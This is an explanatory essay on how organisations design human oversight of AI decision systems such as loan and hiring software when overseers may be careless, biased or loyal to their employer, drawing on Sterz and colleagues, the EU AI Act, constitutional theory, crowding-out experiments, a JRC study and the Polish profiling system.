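# Human oversight of AI systems that does not depend on the good intentions of the people in charge

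## Human oversight and what it assumes about the people who carry it out

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of people who watch what the system does and step in when something goes wrong. Laws and company policies call for it where a system's output can lead to someone losing a job, a loan or their liberty. The usual reason is that engineers cannot remove every fault before a system goes into use, so somebody has to catch what remains. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as "the supervision of a system by at least one natural person", typically someone with the authority to influence how the system runs or what effects it has. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a narrower definition, under which oversight is a task that an organisation deliberately assigns to someone, so a clerk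 who happens to notice a mistake is not carrying it out. They also judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

Suppose a bank buys software that ranks loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. The company that wrote the software is the developer ("provider" in EU law), and the bank, which uses it, is the deployer. Everyone inside the bank who runs, uses or supervises the software is an operator, from the loan officer who reads the rankings to the director who decided to buy it. An overseer's task is to monitor the system or its use and to intervene. If the bank has told the loan officer to check each ranking before letters go out to applicants, she is an overseer and also a reviewer, meaning someone who checks single outputs before they take effect. An analyst who looks for a pattern in a month of refusals is an overseer but not a reviewer. An inspector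 from a public authority can also be an overseer, but he is not an operator because he does not work for the bank.

These words name roles, and one person can fill several. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system to read scans and also overrides it when it is wrong. The loan officer likewise uses the rankings to do her job and is also supposed to be the check on them.

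### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues ask when a person in such a role is effective. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and they propose four conditions, all of which the person must meet.

Causal power is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, here the risk. The loan officer has it if she can overturn a ranking and the bank then acts on her decision. If the software files her objection and sends the refusal anyway, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work.

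Epistemic access means that the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what they could do about it.

An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through. Someone who is severely sleep-deprived or having a seizure lacks it. A healthy person may also lack it if her job is so uneventful that nobody could stay focused on it.

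An overseer has fitting intentions for the role if she aims to mitigate risks while giving proper weight to other things that matter, such as the interests of the system's users.

Sterz and colleagues show why they think fitting intentions are necessary by imagining a racist who oversees a university's admissions system. He can override the system's outputs (causal power), understands them (epistemic access) and has self-control. He uses these abilities to overrule the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The three conditions measure how much a person can do, so a clearer display and a quicker override button would help him discriminate more efficiently. They also argue that these three conditions together make a person morally responsible. The racist is therefore fully responsible for what he does, though he is useless as a safeguard. An effective overseer, on their account,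 is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

The condition concerns what an overseer intends, whatever her reasons. A loan officer who looks for errors only because the bank docks her pay for those she misses still intends to find them. Sterz and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say that external motivation and a duty to explain oneself can help give overseers the right intentions. They also warn that an overseer who must write a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if she doubts that she could defend overriding it. A designer can therefore give the overseer an incentive to want the right thing, or make the outcome depend less on what she wants.

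Their definition of effectiveness covers a single overseer. They allow that several people can share responsibility for a risk, but they set group responsibility aside for simplicity. But anyone who has to design or judge an oversight arrangement needs to know whether it can work when some of its overseers lack fitting intentions. What is necessary in one person may not be necessary in every member of a group. A bank could employ a bigoted loan officer and still treat its applicants fairly if someone else sees her refusals and can reverse them in time. Good individuals don't guarantee a good arrangement either. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffused responsibility, where each person leaves the job to the other.

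### Four overseers who fail for different reasons

People who lack good intentions may have little else in common, so a measure that stops one of them may not stop another. It helps to distinguish four cases, the last of which is a person with good intentions.

An overseer who means harm wants what the role exists to prevent. In the bank, this is the loan officer who turns down applicants with foreign names regardless of their ranking, or who approves a friend's application in return for money. Such a person will put effort into the scheme, including into hiding it.

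The overseer who saves effort has nothing against the applicants, but he accepts every ranking because he wants to get through the pile. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, treats the crash as an example of the false belief that operators are *able* to do the task, partly because crash investigators found that Uber's design had not done enough to keep the driver watching. It is hard to tell whether an overseer is unwilling or unable to pay attention.

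An overseer who serves her employer's aims against the people affected may be diligent and, by her own standards, honest. If the software steers poor applicants towards overpriced loans and the bank profits, she sees nothing to correct. Job design alone can put a decent person in this position. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the ranking. If the only remedy for an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager's two duties conflict.

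An overseer with good intentions may still lack the power, knowledge or self-control to do the task. The EDPS quotes Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the irony of installing a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then giving the operator what she called the impossible task of checking that it is working.

This person belongs on the list because the bank may be unable to tell her from the others. A reviewer can click "approve" out of malice, laziness, loyalty to the firm or confusion, but the remedies are quite different. Better training would help the confused reviewer and would probably make the malicious one more dangerous.

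### Automation bias

Even a capable and willing reviewer tends to rely on the machine. Automation bias, in the definition Sterz and colleagues quote, is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The EDPS reports a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They were trained specialists, and there is no reason to think they wished their patients ill.

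Part of the cause is that it is reasonable to trust a reliable machine. If the loan software has been right for months, it makes sense for the officer to spend her attention elsewhere, until the software fails. When nothing bad happens for a while, this inattention becomes a habit, for which Sterz and colleagues borrow the term "learned carelessness". They are unsure whether it is a loss of self-control or a change in the person's intentions. Their uncertainty seems right, because a reviewer who tries and fails to stay attentive can stop trying without ever deciding to. Seeing the output first also affects how people read the case. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant will notice the facts that fit it.

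Some people make the opposite mistake of trusting themselves too much and overriding accurate outputs. Rewarding overrides whether or not they were correct would only replace one error with the other.

### Before the decision and after it

First-degree oversight can change a decision before it is made, while second-degree oversight reviews a decision afterwards and may correct it. A loan officer who can alter a ranking before the bank replies to the applicant exercises first-degree oversight. An auditor who reads the records at the end of the quarter exercises second-degree oversight, as does a complaints panel that reopens a refusal.

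The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight because it lets a person step in before the output takes effect. This matters a great deal for some decisions, such as arrests. A man wrongly picked out by a system has still been harmed even if an officer releases him an hour later. A refused loan is easier to repair, though the applicant may have lost the house by then.

Later review can help reveal bad intentions that are hard to see in a single case. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can monitor fairness between groups across many decisions, whereas a reviewer of single cases sees one file at a time. A loan officer who means harm can give a plausible reason for each refusal, and the pattern may only show when two hundred refusals are compared. The reviewer also faces pressure from a queue and a manager, while an auditor who checks decisions later may face pressure from a client who can hire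 somebody else next year.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, along with employment, education and law enforcement, so the bank's software would normally fall under the rule. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The developer either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out.

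Article 14(4) then sets out what the overseers must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it misbehaves
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

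For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Sterz and colleagues compared this list, in a near-final version of the Act, with their own conditions. The powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the items on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent", because the law deals with actions. They see two partial substitutes, the clause on automation bias and the heavy penalties in Article 99, but both have limited effect. Awareness of a bias helps someone who wants to avoid it. A fine on the bank affects the loan officer only through what the bank then does about her, and the bank will do least where the managers like the skewed rankings and expect nobody to find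 out.

The Act obliges developers to deliver systems with which overseers are "enabled" to do the things on this list, but nothing in the article obliges anyone to find out whether the overseers want to do them. The racist admissions officer could have every ability on the list. A lawyer might argue that the Act covers an overseer's abuse of the override button, since Article 14(2) includes risks that arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and such abuse is foreseeable. But the Act's explanatory text suggests otherwise. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override and a system that is responsive to its human operator. These measures protect against the system and presume that the operator means well. There is a decent reason for leaving motives out, since an inspector can test whether a stop button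 works but has no such test for what its operator wants.

No bank has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the loan software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Legislators postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Systems of a type and model lawfully on the market before the rules apply may stay there without new obligations unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline whatever their age. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts that deadline in August 2030. The Omnibus also softened a related duty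 that matters for overseers who mean well but cannot do the task. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Fitting intentions as an assumption that may be false

The EDPS addresses the fourth condition more directly than the law does. Its report lists mistaken beliefs about oversight, and among the wrong assumptions about human behaviour is the belief that operators will have appropriate intentions. The EDPS is concerned not only about a single bigoted operator but also about cases where a system and its reviewer agree on an unfair result, such as excessive loan costs for consumers, or wages set to favour the company's profits at the workers' expense. In those cases, no one would see a disagreement between human and machine, and the record would show a working system whose results the reviewer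 had confirmed.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran between 2016 and 2019. The scheme compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported to the social security agency, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. On the EDPS's reading, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system but lacked the right intentions, because management had pushed them to prioritise volume. In this account, the review could become worthless without any hostility towards welfare recipients. The staff's power to override the system may also have been weaker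 than the EDPS suggests, if using it meant missing a target.

As remedies, the EDPS proposes clear role definitions, ethical training, a workplace culture of accountability, and a role for workers and affected communities when organisations design and deploy such systems. Gaube and colleagues also warn about targets that reward quick acceptance, and they offer a template in which an organisation records its overseers' intentions alongside their skills and authority. The template is a useful prompt for an honest organisation, but a dishonest one would write the same answers.

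Most of these proposals try to make the assumption true. Robodebt is a hard case for them because the managers who would have had to define the roles and set the culture were also responsible for the targets. Giving affected people a say is the exception, because it brings in someone whose interests differ from the employer's. It is a small step towards institutionalised distrust, which means designing roles to allow for the possibility that the people who hold them are incompetent or badly motivated.

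## Choosing which kind of operator to design for

Anyone who designs an oversight arrangement has to make an assumption about the people who will carry it out. The bank with the loan software could assume that its loan officers want to catch errors, and focus on giving them good tools. Or it could assume that some of them will take bribes or stop reading the files, and arrange the work to limit the damage they can do. The second approach costs more because it adds countersignatures, logs and audits, which honest officers don't need and may resent. The argument for taking it anyway is nearly three centuries old and comes from writers on constitutions.

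### The maxim about knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim, which he credited to earlier political writers, that the designer of a government's checks should suppose every man "a knave" with no aim except his private interest. The checks should lead even this man, through his greed and ambition, to serve the public. Without them, people have only the goodwill of their rulers to protect them, which these writers counted as no security at all.

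Hume found it strange that the maxim of supposing everyone a knave could be true in politics but "false in fact". His explanation was that people behave worse in groups. A sense of honour restrains someone who acts alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to ignore everyone else. This account fits the behaviour of the staff in the Robodebt case better than greed does.

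Alexander Hamilton took the maxim directly from Hume. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison turned the same idea into a method. (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.) The people in each office should have both the means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This requires that they have as little say as possible in one another's appointment and not depend on one another for pay. Madison wrote that this policy used rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives", and he thought it was found throughout private as well as public affairs.

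In the bank, Madison's method might mean giving a complaints officer a bonus for each wrongful refusal she uncovers and having her report to someone other than the head of lending. She can be as selfish as the loan officers, though the bonus would also tempt her to report wrongful refusals where there were none. The analogy with government is weak in that refused applicants cannot vote a loan officer out. Madison regarded the government's dependence on the people as the primary control and rival offices as "auxiliary precautions", so the bank would be relying on the auxiliary precautions alone.

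### What the argument has to assume

Applied to the people who run and check an AI system, the argument for designing as if they may be bad needs three premises:

1. An organisation cannot observe people's motives when it appoints them.
2. Motives that were good at the start can change with pay and pressure.
3. One bad office-holder can do more harm than the constraints on everybody cost.

Motives are hidden at appointment. An interview panel can check what a candidate knows, but a bigoted candidate has good reason to give the same answers about fairness as anyone else. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compare designing institutions to hiring a builder who needs a large payment in advance. The customer asks about the builder's reputation and hires only someone who seems honest. She may still have a lawyer draw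 up the contract as if he were a rogue, even while believing he will probably do good work, because the contract exists to protect her if he turns out to be one.

Brennan and Buchanan also expect positions of power to attract people who plan to exploit them, just as the highest bidders for a monopoly auctioned by a government would include whoever planned to exploit it most. This seems unlikely for the job of checking a queue of loan rankings, which is dull and offers little power. It is more plausible for the job of setting the score below which the bank refuses all applicants.

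Motives can also change after the appointment. A bonus for clearing files gives a careful officer a reason to hurry, and so do colleagues who hurry. Brennan and Buchanan work through a game in which everyone does well if all cooperate, but each player gains a little by defecting. Their players are mildly altruistic, and each values a dollar in someone else's pocket at ten cents. A player who cannot tell whom he is facing cooperates only if he expects 90 percent of the people he meets to do the same. Otherwise he protects himself by acting selfishly. The threshold depends on the payoffs they chose, but a reviewer who watches colleagues click "approve" all day for the same salary is in a similar position, and a few such colleagues may be enough to change how she works.

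The argument depends mostly on the premise about harm, which Brennan and Buchanan support with an arithmetic example about monopolies. Suppose that half of all monopolists charge the profit-maximising price, while the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. Their average price is then halfway between the two. An economist who used that average price to calculate society's loss from monopoly would get the wrong answer.

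With a straight-line demand curve, the loss is the area of a triangle whose sides are the output that society loses and the gap between the price charged and the competitive price. Halving the overcharge halves both sides, which leaves a quarter of the area. If half of monopolists are greedy and each causes a loss of *L*, while the others cause none, the average loss is *L*/2, but a monopolist who behaved like the average would cause a loss of only *L*/4. A designer who plans for the average office-holder will therefore underestimate the harm and build too few constraints. To get the right total while treating all office-holders as alike, she would have to assume each is about 71 percent as bad as the worst (0.71 squared is about one half), although the average is only 50 percent.

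This works only if harm grows faster than misconduct, which isn't true of every oversight role. If every wrongful refusal does the same damage, a loan officer who makes twenty does ten times the harm of one who makes two, and planning for the average gives the right total. But if an operator can raise the cut-off score, each further increase refuses safer applicants than the last, so the damage per refusal rises with the number of refusals, as it does in the triangle.

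Even where all three premises hold, they don't settle how much constraint is worthwhile. Brennan and Buchanan's customer may decide that a lawyer costs too much. Brennan and Buchanan also concede that a rule against bad officials will sometimes stop good ones. Their example is a balanced-budget rule that might prevent a far-sighted government from steadying the economy.

The bank can believe that 99 percent of its officers are honest and still have good reason to check all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one officer in a hundred is corrupt and would do £500,000 of damage, and that a check on all officers would prevent half of it. The check then saves an average of £2,500 per officer, and it is worth having if it costs less than that per officer, including the cost of delaying correct decisions.

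### Institutionalised distrust in AI oversight

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) applies this tradition to AI. He distrusts overseers' ability as well as their motives. They may lack the skill to catch a system's errors or have the wrong incentives, as when a reviewer has no time to form her own view or an auditor hopes for repeat business. Both problems can arise in first-degree oversight, before the decision, and in second-degree oversight, after it.

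Laux takes the idea of institutionalised distrust from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka described a "paradox of democracy", in which democracies generate trust partly because their institutions allow for the possibility that officials do not deserve it. Elections, courts and limited terms work as insurance for people who risk trusting someone. The criminologist John Braithwaite gave the example of a jury. Seating twelve citizens instead of one protects a court against the chance that some jurors are corruptible, without accusing any of them.

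Sztompka listed twelve democratic principles that embody this sort of distrust. Laux condenses them into six for AI oversight. ("Competence" in the name of the fourth has its legal meaning, the range of matters over which a body has power.)

| Principle | What it asks for | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for using the system, and evidence that its overseers can do their job | Lack of skill and bad incentives, both before and after the decision |
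| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors | Bad incentives after the decision |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together | Bad incentives before and after the decision; possibly lack of skill |
| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies with bounded powers that check one another | Bad incentives after the decision; possibly lack of skill there |
| Justiciability and accountability | Complaints, appeals and legal claims when oversight fails | Lack of skill and bad incentives, both before and after the decision |
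| Transparency | Public information about how oversight works and how well overseers perform | Lack of skill and bad incentives, both before and after the decision |

Justification is perhaps the most demanding of these. Laux builds on a proposal by the researcher Ben Green to require public bodies to justify their use of an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Bodies without such evidence would have to run experiments to get it. Laux likes this where there is a clear benchmark, such as avoiding injuries. He is warier about fairness, because people disagree about what a fair outcome is and a written justification can make the answer look more certain than it is.

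Transparency includes being clear about whether a human is really involved. Companies have a reason to pretend that one is, because some users dislike dealing with a fully automated system.

The principles can conflict, most clearly over the rotation of auditors. Rotation weakens an auditor's incentive to go easy on a client to win the next commission. But learning to examine an AI system takes time, so an auditor who moves on too soon may never become good at it. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence, but doesn't say how to balance the two.

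Madison faced the same difficulty with judges and made the opposite choice. He made an exception to his rule about separate appointments so that judges could have the right qualifications, and he relied on permanent tenure to end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. Permanent tenure gives judges decades to learn, but it also makes bad ones hard to remove.

Laux wrote mainly about public institutions, and his principles apply somewhat less well to a private bank. For example, he suggests competition between oversight providers to limit the power of any one body, citing Airbus and Boeing's rival approaches to cockpit automation. Competition could well reward skill, but it could also reward leniency where the audited company chooses its auditor. The support for all six principles comes from democratic theory rather than trials with overseers, and Laux calls for more research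 on how incentives affect an overseer's performance.

### Whether distrust damages good motives

The main objection to designing for knaves is that distrust can make honest people less honest. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey made this argument in 1997 in "A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues". Many people do the right thing without a reward or a threat. If the law treats them as cheats, they may conclude that nobody values their honesty and stop being honest. The authorities then see more cheating and tighten the rules again.

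Part of Frey's evidence was that tax evasion was lower in the Swiss cantons where citizens had more direct say in government. This is only a correlation, and the cantons differ in other ways. But if Frey is right, rules that assume people are knaves can help to make them behave like knaves.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested a version of this claim in a two-player game. The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up. The principal starts with none and receives double what the agent gives up. Before the agent chooses, the principal can leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when constrained, so a principal who expected knaves would always impose the minimum.

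Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 5, agents gave about 25 points on average when the principal left them free and about 12 when the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. Imposing a minimum of 20 made little difference (about 27 and 25), because it forced the selfish agents to give roughly as much extra as the others held back. When Kosfeld and Falk asked the agents how they felt about control, most of those who had reacted badly said they saw it as a signal of distrust.

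The economist Samuel Bowles reviewed a wider set of experiments in *Science* in 2008 and found that incentives can backfire when people take them as a sign of distrust or a cue that selfishness is appropriate, feel controlled by them, or learn from them to be more selfish over time. In a well-known case, day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about being late and now felt they were paying for it. A bank that docks a reviewer £5 for each missed error might get a similar result.

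Bowles thought that well-designed incentives could work alongside moral motives. Still, the earlier calculation for the bank left out the cost of crowding out. The check on a hundred officers saved £2,500 per officer. If it also made each of the ninety-nine honest officers careless enough to do £3,000 of damage, the bank's customers would be better off without it.

### Replies to the crowding-out objection

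The effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggests. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums in 2012, with 476 participants. They again found that control discouraged people, but usually not enough to cancel out what the minimum gained.

The game also leaves out the harm that a designer of oversight worries about. Each point that an agent gives up is worth the same to the principal, and the worst an agent can do is give nothing, so the average decides whether control is worthwhile. An overseer who means harm can make the outcome much worse than it would have been with no overseer at all, as the racist admissions officer does. A check that reduces everybody's goodwill somewhat could still be worthwhile if it stops him, but the bank cannot learn whether it would be from an experiment in which nobody can do harm.

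Who imposes the check, and on whom, probably matters too. In the game, one person decided whether to restrict another, which is easy to take personally. A log that records what every operator does, including the chief executive, gives the loan officer less reason to feel singled out. Similarly, jurors don't take it as an insult that they have to decide with eleven other people.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's reply is the most useful for design. He distinguishes a strategy centred on likely deviants from one centred on likely compliers. A designer following the first chooses penalties severe enough to control a knave and applies them to everyone. A designer following the second starts from people who would mostly behave well anyway. She first selects people and arranges their options so that fewer of them have a reason or an opportunity to misbehave. She then looks for sanctions that decent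 people won't find insulting, and reserves heavier ones for the remaining knaves.

For the loan officer, this could mean that applications from her friends and relatives go to someone else. She loses the chance to favour them, and the bank doesn't have to suspect her of anything. If she makes mistakes, her supervisor first discusses them with her, and a formal investigation follows only if the mistakes form a pattern that innocent error can't explain.

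Pettit's strategy depends on somebody noticing the knave. An officer who hides her scheme well looks like a complier and gets the light treatment meant for one. So it seems that detection has to cover everybody from the start, even if punishment doesn't. The title of Braithwaite's 1998 essay on trust and governance, "Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust", fits this approach. The bank would build distrust into its records and procedures, while its managers would treat the staff as people who mean well.

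### Giving overseers better motives

The alternative to designing around bad motives is to try to improve them. Sterz and colleagues list several ways to encourage fitting intentions. One is to hire conscientious people, who tend to be self-disciplined and to follow social norms. Another is training, which can clarify what the role requires and give people practice at spotting errors.

Sterz and colleagues also draw on a model from work psychology in which people are more motivated when their job has variety, forms a recognisable whole, matters to others, gives them some autonomy and lets them see how they are doing. Checking a queue of rankings may well lack most of these. They warn that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying to understand what they are looking at, or may override outputs just to feel needed. The suggestions are sensible, but Sterz and colleagues argue for them from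 general psychology and do not test whether any of them changes an overseer's intentions.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied how people experience the work of oversight. They ran workshops in which four groups of three, drawn from psychology and computer science, oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

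They were happier with other approaches, such as looking for undeserved points where they knew the system was weak, or making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. Some preferred to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This is understandable, but the errors may be in other tests, so being more satisfied doesn't necessarily make someone a better overseer.

In the discussions afterwards, the participants asked for a clear account of their role, insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful part in the process, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with SMART, an established model of good work, to produce twelve considerations for designing oversight interfaces. Under SMART, good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others, and makes tolerable demands.

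Decades of research support the general claim that such conditions affect motivation, but there is much less evidence about AI oversight. Faas and colleagues note that only a few studies have looked at these questions for oversight interfaces, and the interfaces their own participants designed were paper mock-ups. The workshops can show what overseers find frustrating, but not whether a better interface would lead them to catch more errors.

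Treating good intentions as a matter of motivation has a further problem. Faas and colleagues summarise fitting intentions as being motivated to do the job properly. The overseer who saves effort lacks that motivation, but the racist admissions officer is not short of motivation. More autonomy would give him more room to discriminate, and contact with like-minded colleagues could give him the approval that Hume thought removes the restraint of honour. As with Robodebt, an employer will not use training or culture to correct an overseer whose motives suit it.

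Neither approach has much direct evidence from AI oversight. The case for distrust rests on arithmetic and on experience with governments. The experiments behind the crowding-out objection show that control can discourage people, but most of them are short games with small stakes. Research on job design has good evidence about what makes people engaged, but weak evidence about what makes them catch a machine's mistakes. None of these works measures how much harm occurs under an arrangement built for knaves compared with one built for motivated overseers.

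Until someone does, it seems best to vary the assumption with what the role allows its holder to do. A loan officer who checks single files can do limited damage before a pattern shows, and the bank is paying mostly for her attention. It makes sense to give her a decent job, apply routine checks that cover everyone, and save the heavy measures for cases where something looks wrong. The operator who can change the cut-off score for every branch is more like the builder with the advance payment. The harm he can do rises steeply, and so few people hold such a role that the bank risks little goodwill by writing the terms as if each were a rogue.

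## How review fails when the reviewer does not try or wants something else

Suppose the bank's loan officer signs off a refusal that she should have overturned. Her manager could train her, give her fewer files or move her to another job, and the right choice depends on why she let the error through. The manager can ask whether a reviewer who wanted to catch the error would have caught it with the same time, information and authority. If not, the bank should change the conditions of the work. If so, the officer may not have been trying, or she may have wanted the refusal to stand.

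The bank can test this by taking a sample of files in which errors were later found and giving them to several similarly trained officers who have good reason to check carefully. They get the same screen, amount of time and rules for overturning a ranking. If most of them miss the errors, the original officer's motives hardly matter.

"The same time" has to mean the time the reviewer had available, which may be more than she used. An officer who spends four seconds on a file is short of time if she is rushing to get through four hundred more, but not if she then looks at her phone.

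Whether a reviewer has "the same authority" depends partly on what happens to people who use it. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Sometimes reviewers have no authority at all. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm, so better motives among its members would not have helped the students.

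One reason the European Commission gave for funding a study of discrimination in AI-supported decisions was that the right remedy depends on people's intentions. People who use AI badly on purpose may need to be restricted by "hard interventions", whereas people who mean well may only need help.

### An experiment with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a study that the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran in Italy and Germany in 2023.

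The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant did a task that stood for a job, adding up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also played a game that stood for a loan. The applicant received 100 units of play money from a lender, worth about €4.30, which grew to 300, and could then send any amount back.

The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would do well. The "fair" models relied on age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they gave men much higher grades than women, and Germans somewhat higher grades than Italians. The generic models were about 91 to 92 percent accurate and the fair ones about 85 percent, although the researchers did not test either kind on a separate set of applicants.

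Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also broke down each grade, so participants could see that an applicant had gained points for being a man. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

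The participants followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation, whichever AI they had.

Still, the grades influenced whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias about nationality. With the generic AI, participants instead discriminated against women, and also against Italian applicants.

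People who mostly ignored the generic AI still ended up sharing its bias. A recommendation can change the overall result by tipping a few close decisions in the same direction, even if most decisions stay the same. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, and not automation bias. That describes how seldom participants followed the advice, but advice that is seldom followed can still do harm.

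Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices. Before choosing, they had said what sort of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that a prejudiced person could use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this, since stated preferences had about the same influence on choices with either AI as with none. This also means that fair advice did not restrain participants' prejudices.

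The participants had the final say and could see how much gender and nationality contributed to each grade. Somebody determined to be fair could have ignored those two items and compared the rest. This suggests that the participants lacked the will to avoid discrimination, not the ability. But nobody had given them the job of preventing it. They were paid for picking strong performers, and the generic AI was the better predictor of performance. Some may also have come to follow its recommendations without noticing. Their choices alone therefore can't answer the Commission's question of whether discriminatory use of AI is conscious and intended.

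The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who take advice from an AI than about people whose job is to check one. The stakes were also low, since the hiring professionals earned about €6 on average and the bankers €4.40, and no real applicant lost a job or a loan.

### Loyalty to the company

Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews and workshops afterwards. They could tell their own biases apart from those of their organisation and of society at large. But they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness.

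EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, puts this more strongly, saying that professionals "often" prioritised company interests. Thirteen volunteers can't establish how often this happens. But these people expressed the attitude unprompted to researchers who were studying discrimination, which makes it more believable that overseers who serve their employer's aims are common.

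The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and they complained that nobody told them whether their AI-supported decisions had turned out well. Both requests are for help with ability, and a bank could meet them cheaply. But the bank would write the guidance, and if it told the loan officer that overpriced loans to poor applicants were acceptable, an officer with this view of her role would follow it, even if she checked every file carefully.

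### The Polish profiling system

In 2014 the Polish government introduced job-centre software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". It calculated a score from 24 answers, of which eight came from existing records and sixteen were entered by a counsellor during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get almost none in practice. Nobody could appeal against their profile, so only the counsellor could correct it at the time.

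Counsellors could change the software's result but seldom did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that staff altered the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had used the option at least once, so about half knew it worked and had been willing to use it.

Accepting a profile was much easier than changing one. Counsellors could accept a result without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software warned them that it registered all changes. Sterz and colleagues feared that making overseers explain their overrides would have this effect. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, says that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions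 from their supervisors.

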